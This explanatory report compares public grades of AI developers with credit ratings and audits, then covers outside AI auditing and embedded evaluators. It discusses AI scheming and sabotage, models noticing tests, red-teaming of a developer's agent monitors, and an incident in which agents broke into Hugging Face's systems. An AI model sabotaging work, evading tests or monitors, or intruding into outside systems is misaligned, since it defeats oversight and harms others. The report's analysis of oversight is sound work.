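The broadest set of grades is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents, news reports and test results on nine companies, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave grades from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. FLI averaged these into an overall score, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

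Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on their plans to control AI systems that match or surpass human abilities, and none got higher than a D+ in that category.

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, grades only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI's researchers scored twelve of them from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. Saying that the company "will" do something scores higher than saying that it "may consider" it. The median score was 18 per cent. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the paper's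 scores are for older documents, including Anthropic's framework of May 2025.

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scores companies on what they do as well as what they promise. Of its seven weighted categories, risk assessment counts for 27 per cent of the total, and preventing *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly works against its developer, counts for 21 per cent. FLI says the site was last updated in September 2025, so it does not cover any model released in the past year.

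All three graders have scored the five companies in this table. The AI Lab Watch figures are from July 2025.

| Company | FLI (A = 4.0) | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

Anthropic leads in every column, but Meta's position depends on what the grader counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more detail on how a disaster might happen and how Meta will monitor its models after release. The other two graders also give credit for things like safety research, where Google DeepMind does much better than Meta.

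Academics at Stanford and other American universities grade AI developers on openness instead of safety, so a company could earn points for disclosing that its safeguards are poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 items, such as the sources of their training data. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

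These graders are less independent of each other than rival analysts should be. FLI borrows SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on safety frameworks and draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. An error in either source could therefore appear in two sets of grades and look like agreement.

The graders also have some conflicts of interest, though none on the scale of investment banking. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that it then ranked third of twelve. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, took a job at Google after the scores were final. Each paper discloses its conflict, and SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its rank. FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

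Two of FLI's 37 indicators have little to do with how safely a company works. One is whether the company answered FLI's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by FLI, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A careful developer might reasonably disagree with the ban. These indicators probably have little effect on the overall grade, but no one can calculate the effect because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

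### Why a grade is harder to check than a forecast

None of these graders has audited facts to work from. FLI acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It also cannot judge how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer with good practices and a thin framework will score too low, while one that breaks its promises will score too high. For example, xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a system card. Stelling and colleagues say outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

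Analysts can go badly wrong for the same reason. Most analysts covering Enron were still recommending its shares shortly before it went bankrupt in December 2001, because they had relied on false accounts. But most companies' accounts are roughly right in most years, so analysts can usually rely on them. Graders of AI developers have no comparable source of information for any company.

Forecasts also have the advantage over grades that they soon prove right or wrong. An analyst who covers eight companies makes 32 quarterly forecasts a year, and each can be compared with the reported result within months. FLI's reviewers gave OpenAI a C, but no later event will show that it should have been a B or a D.

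Testing the grades against serious accidents would take a long time. Suppose that each of three failing companies has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster each year, and each of three leading companies has a 2 per cent chance. The probability that all three failing companies get through five years without a disaster is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent, and for the leaders it is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 per cent. So even if the grades correctly reflected a fivefold difference in risk, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of no disaster in either group for five years. FLI counts past incidents in its grades, which makes sense, but it can't use the same incidents to show that the grades were right.

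Smaller predictions would give quicker feedback. A grader could forecast whether a developer will publish its next system card on the day it releases the model, or whether outside testers will break its new safeguards within a month. After a few years, readers would know which graders to trust.

Analysts also have readers who act on their work. An investor who believes a forecast can buy or sell within minutes, and managers notice when the share price moves. AI grades are free, and it is less clear who uses them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) linked the grades to questions about how suppliers manage safety, but warned that they do not certify how safely a particular model works in use. A customer choosing a chatbot for its call centre would need that information about the model.

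Nobody buys the grades, so the graders have no customers to please. But they depend on volunteers, donors and universities, and coverage can stop, as it seems to have at AI Lab Watch.

The graders also have little power to question managers. Only five of the nine companies answered FLI's survey in 2026. FLI published the answers in full, so every reader learned the same things at the same time, much as Regulation FD requires of listed companies. The other four companies lost some credit for not answering, but no shareholders were watching to see whether they did.

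### Does publicity change what developers do?

Grades can be useful without being exact. FLI says it aims to put pressure on companies' reputations, and a developer may improve because it dislikes ranking below its rivals. Comparison can also make it harder for a company to claim that a commitment is impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best parts of every rival's framework would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. For most of what it would have to add, at least one competitor has already made such a commitment.

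The best evidence that this kind of pressure works comes from the transparency index. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers used only what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to send in reports, and the average rose to 58. Wan and colleagues say that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, including the computing power used to train their models. The companies that took part were probably more willing to be open than the rest, but they still published this information in response to the index.

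Much of this progress did not last. The average score fell to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers had made the test harder and added less open companies such as xAI. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Some of the decline came from companies withholding information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, one of the most open developers, disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

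In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, publicity can bring a poor performer up to the average but gives the leaders little reason to improve further.

A company can also publish more without becoming safer. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 in the 2026 edition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gained about a fifth of a point, but such small gains mean little because some of the indicators and reviewers had changed. In 2026 FLI also reported that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as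 capabilities grow* (2026) described this as voluntary safety measures starting to erode before governments had put anything durable in their place.

The graders may have more influence by shaping laws than by embarrassing companies. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 transparency index contributed to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose certain information. Companies that had ignored a low score then had a legal duty to publish some of what the researchers had asked for.

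## Credit ratings and whether AI risk can be graded the same way

There is no agreement on what future event would prove a public grade of an AI developer wrong. Credit ratings are easier to check because a borrower either repays on time or doesn't. Rating agencies have kept repayment records for decades, and their worst failure came when they graded a financial product with almost no repayment history.

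### What a rating measures

S&P Global, the largest rating agency, describes a credit rating as an opinion about a borrower's ability and willingness to pay its debts in full and on time. Its grades run from AAA, the safest, to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Investors call grades of BBB− and above *investment grade* and lower grades *speculative* or *junk*.

The borrower usually requests the rating and pays for it. Analysts study its accounts, question its managers and may see confidential plans. A committee then chooses the grade, and the agency raises or lowers it as the borrower's prospects change.

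S&P's grades mainly reflect the chance of default. Moody's, its main rival, also counts how much lenders would lose:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost

If a borrower has a 2 per cent chance of default and its lenders would then lose half their money, the expected loss is 1 per cent of the loan. If the lenders could seize a building and so lose only a tenth, the expected loss would be 0.2 per cent.

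Rating agencies publish tables of what happened to the borrowers they rated. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives average default rates for companies from 1981 to 2024.

| Grade | Default within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
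| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

AA companies, which the table leaves out, defaulted slightly less often over five years (0.28 per cent) than AAA companies. S&P says small samples can produce such results when default is very unlikely in both groups. Newer data from a smaller agency also show that lower ratings generally have more defaults. KBRA (2026) reports that from 2011 to 2025 its speculative ratings had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of its investment-grade ones.

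The order of the grades is more stable than the default rate within each grade. Only 0.25 per cent of B companies defaulted in 2007, but 13.84 per cent did in 1991. The scale is therefore *ordinal*, meaning that a grade ranks a borrower relative to others but does not correspond to a fixed probability of default. Grades also change. On average, 87 per cent of AAA companies still have that grade after one year, and half have it after five. Some changes come too late. Silicon Valley Bank was rated BBB+ a year before it failed in March 2023, soon after a clean audit.

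### What investors learn from a rating

Default tables do not show that ratings tell investors anything new. An agency might be reading the same accounts as everyone else. It also often downgrades a company just after bad news has come out, so a fall in the share price may be due to the news rather than the downgrade.

Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, separated rating information from other news about the companies by studying a change Moody's made in April 1982. Moody's split most of its letter grades into three numbered steps, so that an Aa bond became Aa1, Aa2 or Aa3. It did this for all bonds at once and without warning, and nothing had changed at the companies. Mora and Aintablian (2006), in *A Fabricated Ceiling?*, call Kliger and Sarig's paper the only earlier study of a change in rating procedures that reflected rating information alone.

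When the new grade was better than investors had expected, the company's debt rose in value and its shares fell, but the total value of the company did not change. This makes sense if the grade told investors how risky the company was. Suppose a company owes £100 million next year, and its assets will then be worth either £90 million or £130 million, with equal chances. On average, lenders will get £95 million and shareholders £15 million. If the assets will instead be worth either £60 million or £160 million, lenders will get £80 million on average and shareholders £30 million. The total is £110 million in both cases, but lenders prefer the safer company and shareholders the riskier one.

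Option prices also showed that investors expected the share price to swing less after a good surprise. Investors evidently believed that Moody's knew something they didn't, although this does not prove that Moody's was right.

Ratings may be useful even without private information. The first ones, which John Moody published for railroad bonds in 1909, had no legal role, and investors could largely have worked them out from public sources. Yet *The Value of Ratings* (Frydman, Hilt and Bernstein, 2025) found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank substantially for bonds that received a rating. Dealers widen this gap to protect themselves from better-informed traders, so ratings seem to have reduced information asymmetry. This is encouraging for people who grade AI developers from public documents, though railroad investors had the advantage of seeing whether a railroad had paid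 its interest.

### Ratings in legal rules

A rating can also be valuable to a borrower because regulations rely on it, whether or not it is accurate. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds rated highly by an agency it recognised. Later rules used ratings to limit what money market funds and some pension funds could buy.

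Suppose a fund may buy only investment-grade bonds. A company rated BB+, one step below investment grade, cannot sell to that fund at any interest rate. The company would pay for a BBB− even if no investor believed the grade. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, uses the term *regulatory licence* for an agency's power to decide how such rules apply.

Rating agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s although, in Partnoy's view, their ratings had become much less informative. He argued that they prospered because the rules protected a few recognised agencies from competition and made borrowers need them. He proposed that regulators use *credit spreads*, the extra interest that investors demand from riskier borrowers, instead of ratings.

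The evidence supports only part of this. In Kliger and Sarig's experiment, seven years after the SEC's rule, investors still learned something from Moody's. The new steps left each bond in its old letter class, so rules that depended on the letter cannot easily explain the result. Partnoy objected that agencies keep their default tables looking good by downgrading companies once the trouble is obvious. This does happen. In 2024, almost 92 per cent of the rated companies that defaulted had already fallen to CCC+ or below. But late downgrades do not improve the five-year figures, which use the grades from five years earlier, and those earlier grades still rank companies roughly in order of default risk.

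According to *Ratings Reform* (2011), critics who blame the licence would take ratings out of the rules, while those who blame conflicts of interest would make agencies easier to sue or limit borrowers' freedom to choose an agency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed agencies to more lawsuits and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

Some proposals for AI audits would create a new licence of this kind. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises one from the non-profit Fathom. Under that proposal, a government would license private checkers called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and developers that passed an IVO's checks would get partial protection from lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to look for the most lenient IVO. The government could revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to ensure its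 safety standards, but only if it noticed the failure.

### The failure of mortgage ratings

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices called *tranches*. The top tranche was paid first and the bottom one took the first losses, so even a pool of risky loans could support a fairly safe top tranche. The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks pooled those too, in products called *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), and sliced each pool again with a new AAA tranche on top. The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that the previously obscure CDO transformed the mortgage market by creating new demand for the lower tranches.

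How safe a top tranche is depends on whether the assets beneath it fail together. Suppose a CDO holds ten equal assets, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming worthless, and its AAA investors lose money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the investors have about a 1.3 per cent chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each asset has a 55 per cent chance of failing if they do and a 5 per cent chance if they don't. Each asset's overall chance of failing is still 10 per cent, but the AAA investors now have a 9 per cent chance of losing money.

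Rating agencies had to guess how closely loan defaults would be linked. Subprime loans, made to people with weak credit records, had only recently become common, and nobody had seen how they would perform in a nationwide fall in house prices, which began in 2006.

Analysts also often overrode their own model when rating CDOs. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big agencies to compare the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have graded AAA with the share that actually got the grade. An earlier draft (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that 84 per cent of the adjustments were upward and that the average AAA share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the model would have graded 42.6 per cent as AAA, but the agency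 graded 69.4 per cent as AAA.

Overriding a model is sensible if analysts know something it leaves out, but Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the managers' experience, insurance or other protections. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. With both problems taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only as much protection as a BBB tranche should have. The 2009 draft estimated that the 916 CDOs were worth about $86 billion less than their ratings implied.

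Banks could also shop around. If a bank and an agency disagreed about a CDO, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. This can inflate grades even if every agency is honest. If three agencies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of overrating a CDO by mistake, there is a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one will overrate it. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found suggestive evidence of shopping. Tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008.

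Benmelech and Dlugosz also counted more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities during the crisis. According to HousingWire, a US Senate subcommittee concluded that inaccurate AAA ratings were a key cause of the crisis and that the mass downgrades triggered the collapse in trading of these securities.

### Who paid and what history was missing

An agency paid by investors would also have had to guess how subprime loans behave when house prices fall nationwide. S&P's record suggests that this missing history mattered a great deal. Borrowers pay for its company ratings too, yet only 0.34 per cent of AAA companies defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49 per cent of AAA securities in structured finance, the category that includes CDOs. The comparison is imperfect because a few large banks brought in much of the CDO business and had more power over an agency than a single company usually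 has.

Ratings shopping did depend on who paid, since a bank could choose the agency and withhold most of the fee. The adjustments probably arose both because analysts had little historical data to check their judgments against and because the fees gave agencies a reason to favour the banks. But Griffin and Tang could not observe anyone's motives, and S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that the agency lowered its standards to please customers.

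Securities rated AAA met only the AA standard, and a lack of historical data cannot explain why. The agency had published its standard, and most new CDOs began to meet it around April 2007. An inspector with access to the files could have found the mismatch years earlier by comparing two numbers.

Scholl focuses on how rating agencies were paid. An agency that refused to give a AAA rating lost the business to a rival, while any penalty for giving one was about a decade away. He expects independent verification organizations (IVOs) to behave the same way, and points out that assigning them to developers at random would weaken their incentive to develop better tests. Random assignment also wouldn't fix the lack of historical data, which is an even bigger problem for AI than it was for collateralized debt obligations.

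### Why a clean record proves little

An auditor needs to check about 3/p items and find no errors to rule out an error rate of p, and the same rule applies to years without a disaster. Suppose a grader wants to show from experience alone that a developer has less than a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a severe event, such as a cyberattack that kills many people. The grader would need about 3,000 developer-years (3/0.001) without such an event, which would take six frontier developers about 500 years to accumulate.

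S&P had rated 1,349 companies at the start of 1981, so even then it could collect 3,000 company-years in a little over two years. The next table uses S&P's one-year default rates to show how long six AI developers would need to rule out similar levels of risk.

| Annual risk to rule out | Grade with that default rate | Developer-years without an event | Years with six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
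| 26.12% | CCC/C | 10 | 2 |
| 2.93% | B | 101 | 17 |
| 0.56% | BB | 534 | 89 |
| 0.14% | BBB | 2,140 | 357 |
| 0.1% | Between BBB and A | 3,000 | 500 |

After ten years without a severe event, the six developers would have shown only that the risk is below about 5 per cent a year, which is better than a CCC rating but not as good as a B. If one event occurred, showing that the risk is below 0.1 per cent a year would take about 4,740 developer-years in total, instead of 3,000.

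Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes that every year is an independent test of the same thing. Developers replace their models often, so a clean record with old models may be weak evidence about the next one. They also use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's models may be present in every company's, just as falling house prices hurt many mortgage pools at once. The real risk could still be far below 0.1 per cent, but a clean record could not prove that within a human lifetime.

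### Scoring smaller events

Agencies have a milder version of this problem with their best borrowers. Since 1981, no company that S&P rated AAA at the start of a year has defaulted during that year. But companies are usually downgraded before they default, and S&P can count the downgrades. In an average year, 0.05 per cent of AAA companies fall to CCC/C, and 26 per cent of CCC/C companies default. Multiplying the two gives a 0.013 per cent chance that an AAA company will default by this route within two years. Adding the routes through other grades gives a total of about 0.017 per cent. The actual two-year default rate is 0.03 per cent, which is reasonably close for such a rare event.

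Graders of AI developers could likewise count incidents and near misses, such as an attempted theft of model weights that security staff stopped at the last moment. Suppose a good grade meant an average of two such events a year and a bad grade meant ten. A developer that deserved the good grade would have six or more events in a year less than 2 per cent of the time, while one that deserved the bad grade would have five or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Most wrong grades would therefore be discovered within a year or two.

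Tests of single safeguards are faster still. A tester can send 3,000 dangerous requests to a misuse filter in a day. If the filter blocks them all, its miss rate for requests of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent. But combining such results raises the same problem as rating CDOs, because failures may be correlated. If a filter misses 1 per cent of attacks and a separate monitor misses 10 per cent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past both if their failures are independent. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, one in 100 gets past both. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

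Graders also have to find out about incidents. A lender knows at once when a payment is late, but often only the developer knows about a near miss. A grader who relied on reported incidents could give worse grades to the companies that look hardest for problems.

It is also hard to know how often a near miss would turn into a disaster. If a developer has ten near misses a year and one in 1,000 would become a disaster, the annual risk is about 1 per cent. If only one in 100,000 would, it is 0.01 per cent. S&P can count how many CCC/C companies default, but no one has comparable data for AI. Scores based on incidents and tests could therefore help rank developers, as credit ratings rank borrowers, without measuring how likely a disaster is.

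### Existing grades of AI risk

Several developers already assign risk levels to their own models. OpenAI's safety framework has thresholds called High and Critical for dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make mass-casualty weapons. These levels mainly describe what a model could do and the safeguards it therefore needs. They are closer to what auditors call inherent risk, the risk before any controls, whereas a credit rating covers the risk that remains after them.

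Anthropic came closer to a rating in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would deliberately sabotage people's work. It judged the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion. Like a rating agency, METR gave readers a second opinion, but neither organisation could check "very low" against a record of past outcomes, as rating agencies can check their grades against past defaults.

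MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives chatbots one of five grades from Poor to Excellent in its AILuminate benchmark. To earn an Excellent, a chatbot must give unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the test prompts. This rate is measured, but per answer rather than per developer per year. A chatbot that received a million similar prompts could give almost 1,000 unsafe answers and still qualify as Excellent. The letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are not based on a measured rate of this kind.

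The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 grade how much confidence an audit can give, though they could easily be mistaken for risk grades. A thorough audit might give readers high confidence that a developer is dangerous, and a quick audit that finds nothing wrong might still give them little reason to think the developer is safe.

Before 2008, credit ratings used a single grade that did not separate the level of risk from the strength of the evidence for it. A company and a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) could both be rated AAA, even though the company's rating was based on decades of default records and the CDO's depended on a guess about house prices. A useful grade for an AI developer would state the risk and the strength of the evidence separately, for example "low risk, weak evidence". Otherwise, a customer who sees a developer advertising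 the highest assurance level may think it means very low risk, as a AAA rating does.

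## What outside auditors of AI developers do and what they may see

How much confidence an AI audit deserves depends on what the auditor examined and what the developer withheld. Outside assessors have tested models before release, reviewed developers' reports and investigated an accident. In late 2026 they also began working inside two of the developers. The terms of their work differ widely, even between assessors at the same developer.

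### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues define *frontier AI auditing* as a rigorous check by a third party that has deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards.

By this definition the Future of Life Institute's grades are not audits, because its reviewers work from public documents and a survey. A team that attacks one model before its release and reports the results has done an evaluation, which can be part of an audit. If a developer says that its misuse filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, an evaluator can test this by sending such requests. An auditor should also check whether every product uses the filter, which employees can switch it off and whether anybody reads its alerts.

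Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including systems that only its employees use. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The public may get a shortened report, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full one. Because developers keep changing their models, each report should state the conditions under which its findings hold and should lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

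Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models. They know this work, but their employers would also get more of it if developers adopted the proposal.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor examines and how much they have to take the company's word for.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
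|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of what the company says | Best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company too, with more non-public information | Less of what the company says | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
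| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out material deception | Very little | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, and they call for research and trial audits to change this. The technical difficulty is easiest to see at AAL-4. If a developer gives its auditor what it says is a complete list of the models it has trained, the auditor can examine every model on the list but cannot tell from the list whether the developer left one out.

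To find a model missing from the list, the auditor needs other evidence of it. Training uses a lot of computing power, so the auditor could compare the list with records from the data centres. If the chips did 100 units of work and the listed models account for 90, the company has to explain the other 10. But this works only if the company cannot alter the records. Financial auditors have a similar problem with debts that a company leaves out of its books, but they can ask its bank.

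AAL-4 also requires more than a statutory audit, since good forgeries can deceive a competent financial auditor. AAL-2 is probably more comparable to financial auditing, at least in its aims.

### Four kinds of access

Researchers distinguish four kinds of access that a developer can give:

- *Black-box* access lets the auditor send requests to a model and read its answers, as a customer does.
- *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
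- *White-box* access opens up the model's weights and activations, and lets the auditor retrain the model as an experiment.
- *Outside-the-box* access covers everything around the model, including training data, code, internal test results, records of decisions and conversations with staff.

A developer might claim that its model never deliberately sabotages the software it writes. An auditor with black-box access can give the model programming tasks and look for planted errors. If the auditor finds none, the model may be reliable, or it may have recognised the test. With grey-box access, the auditor might see that the model nearly chose a harmful line of code. White-box access would let the auditor look inside the model for signs that it recognised the test. With outside-the-box access, the auditor could search records of the model's work within the company and check whether its training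 had rewarded sabotage.

A thorough audit needs access to both a model's weights and the company's records. Without the records, even an auditor with complete access to the weights cannot tell who is able to copy them, and an auditor who has only the records has to trust the company's test results.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for scheming, says in *All Science Papers* that looking inside a model gives more confidence in safety claims than testing its answers alone. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that timing matters too, because outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have used earlier versions internally for months. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own monitoring, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested.

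In June 2026, before evaluators worked inside the companies, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, answered a questionnaire in writing, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, which customers do not normally see. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. A financial auditor discusses a draft with the company's managers, but they have no right to approve the opinion.

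### Checking a developer's own report

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. These reviews resemble a financial audit more closely, since the company makes a statement and an outsider judges whether the evidence supports it.

In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR listed seven kinds of evidence that Anthropic had cited publicly, including tests of the models' abilities, observations of models already in use, and trials with "model organisms". These are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can check whether their methods detect the misbehavior.

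METR accepted the pilot report's conclusion, but not everything in a later report by Anthropic, from February 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. To use an invented number, if all 20 people who answer a survey agree, up to 14 per cent of their colleagues might still not agree. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

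METR criticised the argument, but the conclusion could still be true. Even so, someone who read only Anthropic's report might not have noticed the weakness, and the review shows that an assessor can publicly disagree with a developer it works with.

A review of this kind still depends heavily on what the developer chooses to present. METR went further in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own.) METR reports finding several new vulnerabilities. Financial auditors do much the same when they test a company's internal controls instead of just reading the manual that describes them.

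### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes a team of three, two from METR and one from another non-profit. They had two days at OpenAI's offices at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

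According to METR's report, published in August, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had divided these items and read for eight hours a day during their six days on site, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, although the investigators said these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

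An auditor can partly deal with this by checking samples of the AI's work. If humans reread 300 random messages that the AI marked as unimportant and agree about all of them, the AI's error rate on such messages is probably below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 70,000 is 700 messages, and one of them could explain the attack. A sample could miss that message, just as a financial auditor's sample could miss a single forged contract, so the investigators also have to work out where the worst evidence would be and read that part themselves.

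The investigation was useful despite these limits, because it gave the public an account of the incident from people who did not work for OpenAI. But it came after the damage, and six days is a short time to understand how a company works.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outsiders work inside their companies as *embedded evaluators*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says this access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

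METR still cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, meaning the design of their neural networks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak the architecture, though it says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. Large accounting firms also audit competing companies, relying on duties of confidentiality and separate teams. Similarly, the six employees may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which limits access to selected people within METR.

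Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can insist on removing information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, so METR seems to have negotiated well.

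Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the top of three tiers the company is setting up. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than those in the top tier but may also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review.

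*Review of the CB Risk Determination* shows why some outsiders want such reviews to become routine. It examined Anthropic's judgment that its model Mythos 5.1 posed limited chemical and biological risks, and noted that the judgment relied largely on subjective evidence. The reviewers could not check that evidence from outside the company. They asked Anthropic to let a third party see all the non-public data and ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio had done with the earlier report.

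Anthropic's evaluators also include the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. When Anthropic announced the deal in September, it promised access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, but was still working out the details. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, whereas METR uses its own funds.

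Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. A bank has to let its examiners in, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November 2026. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

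| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
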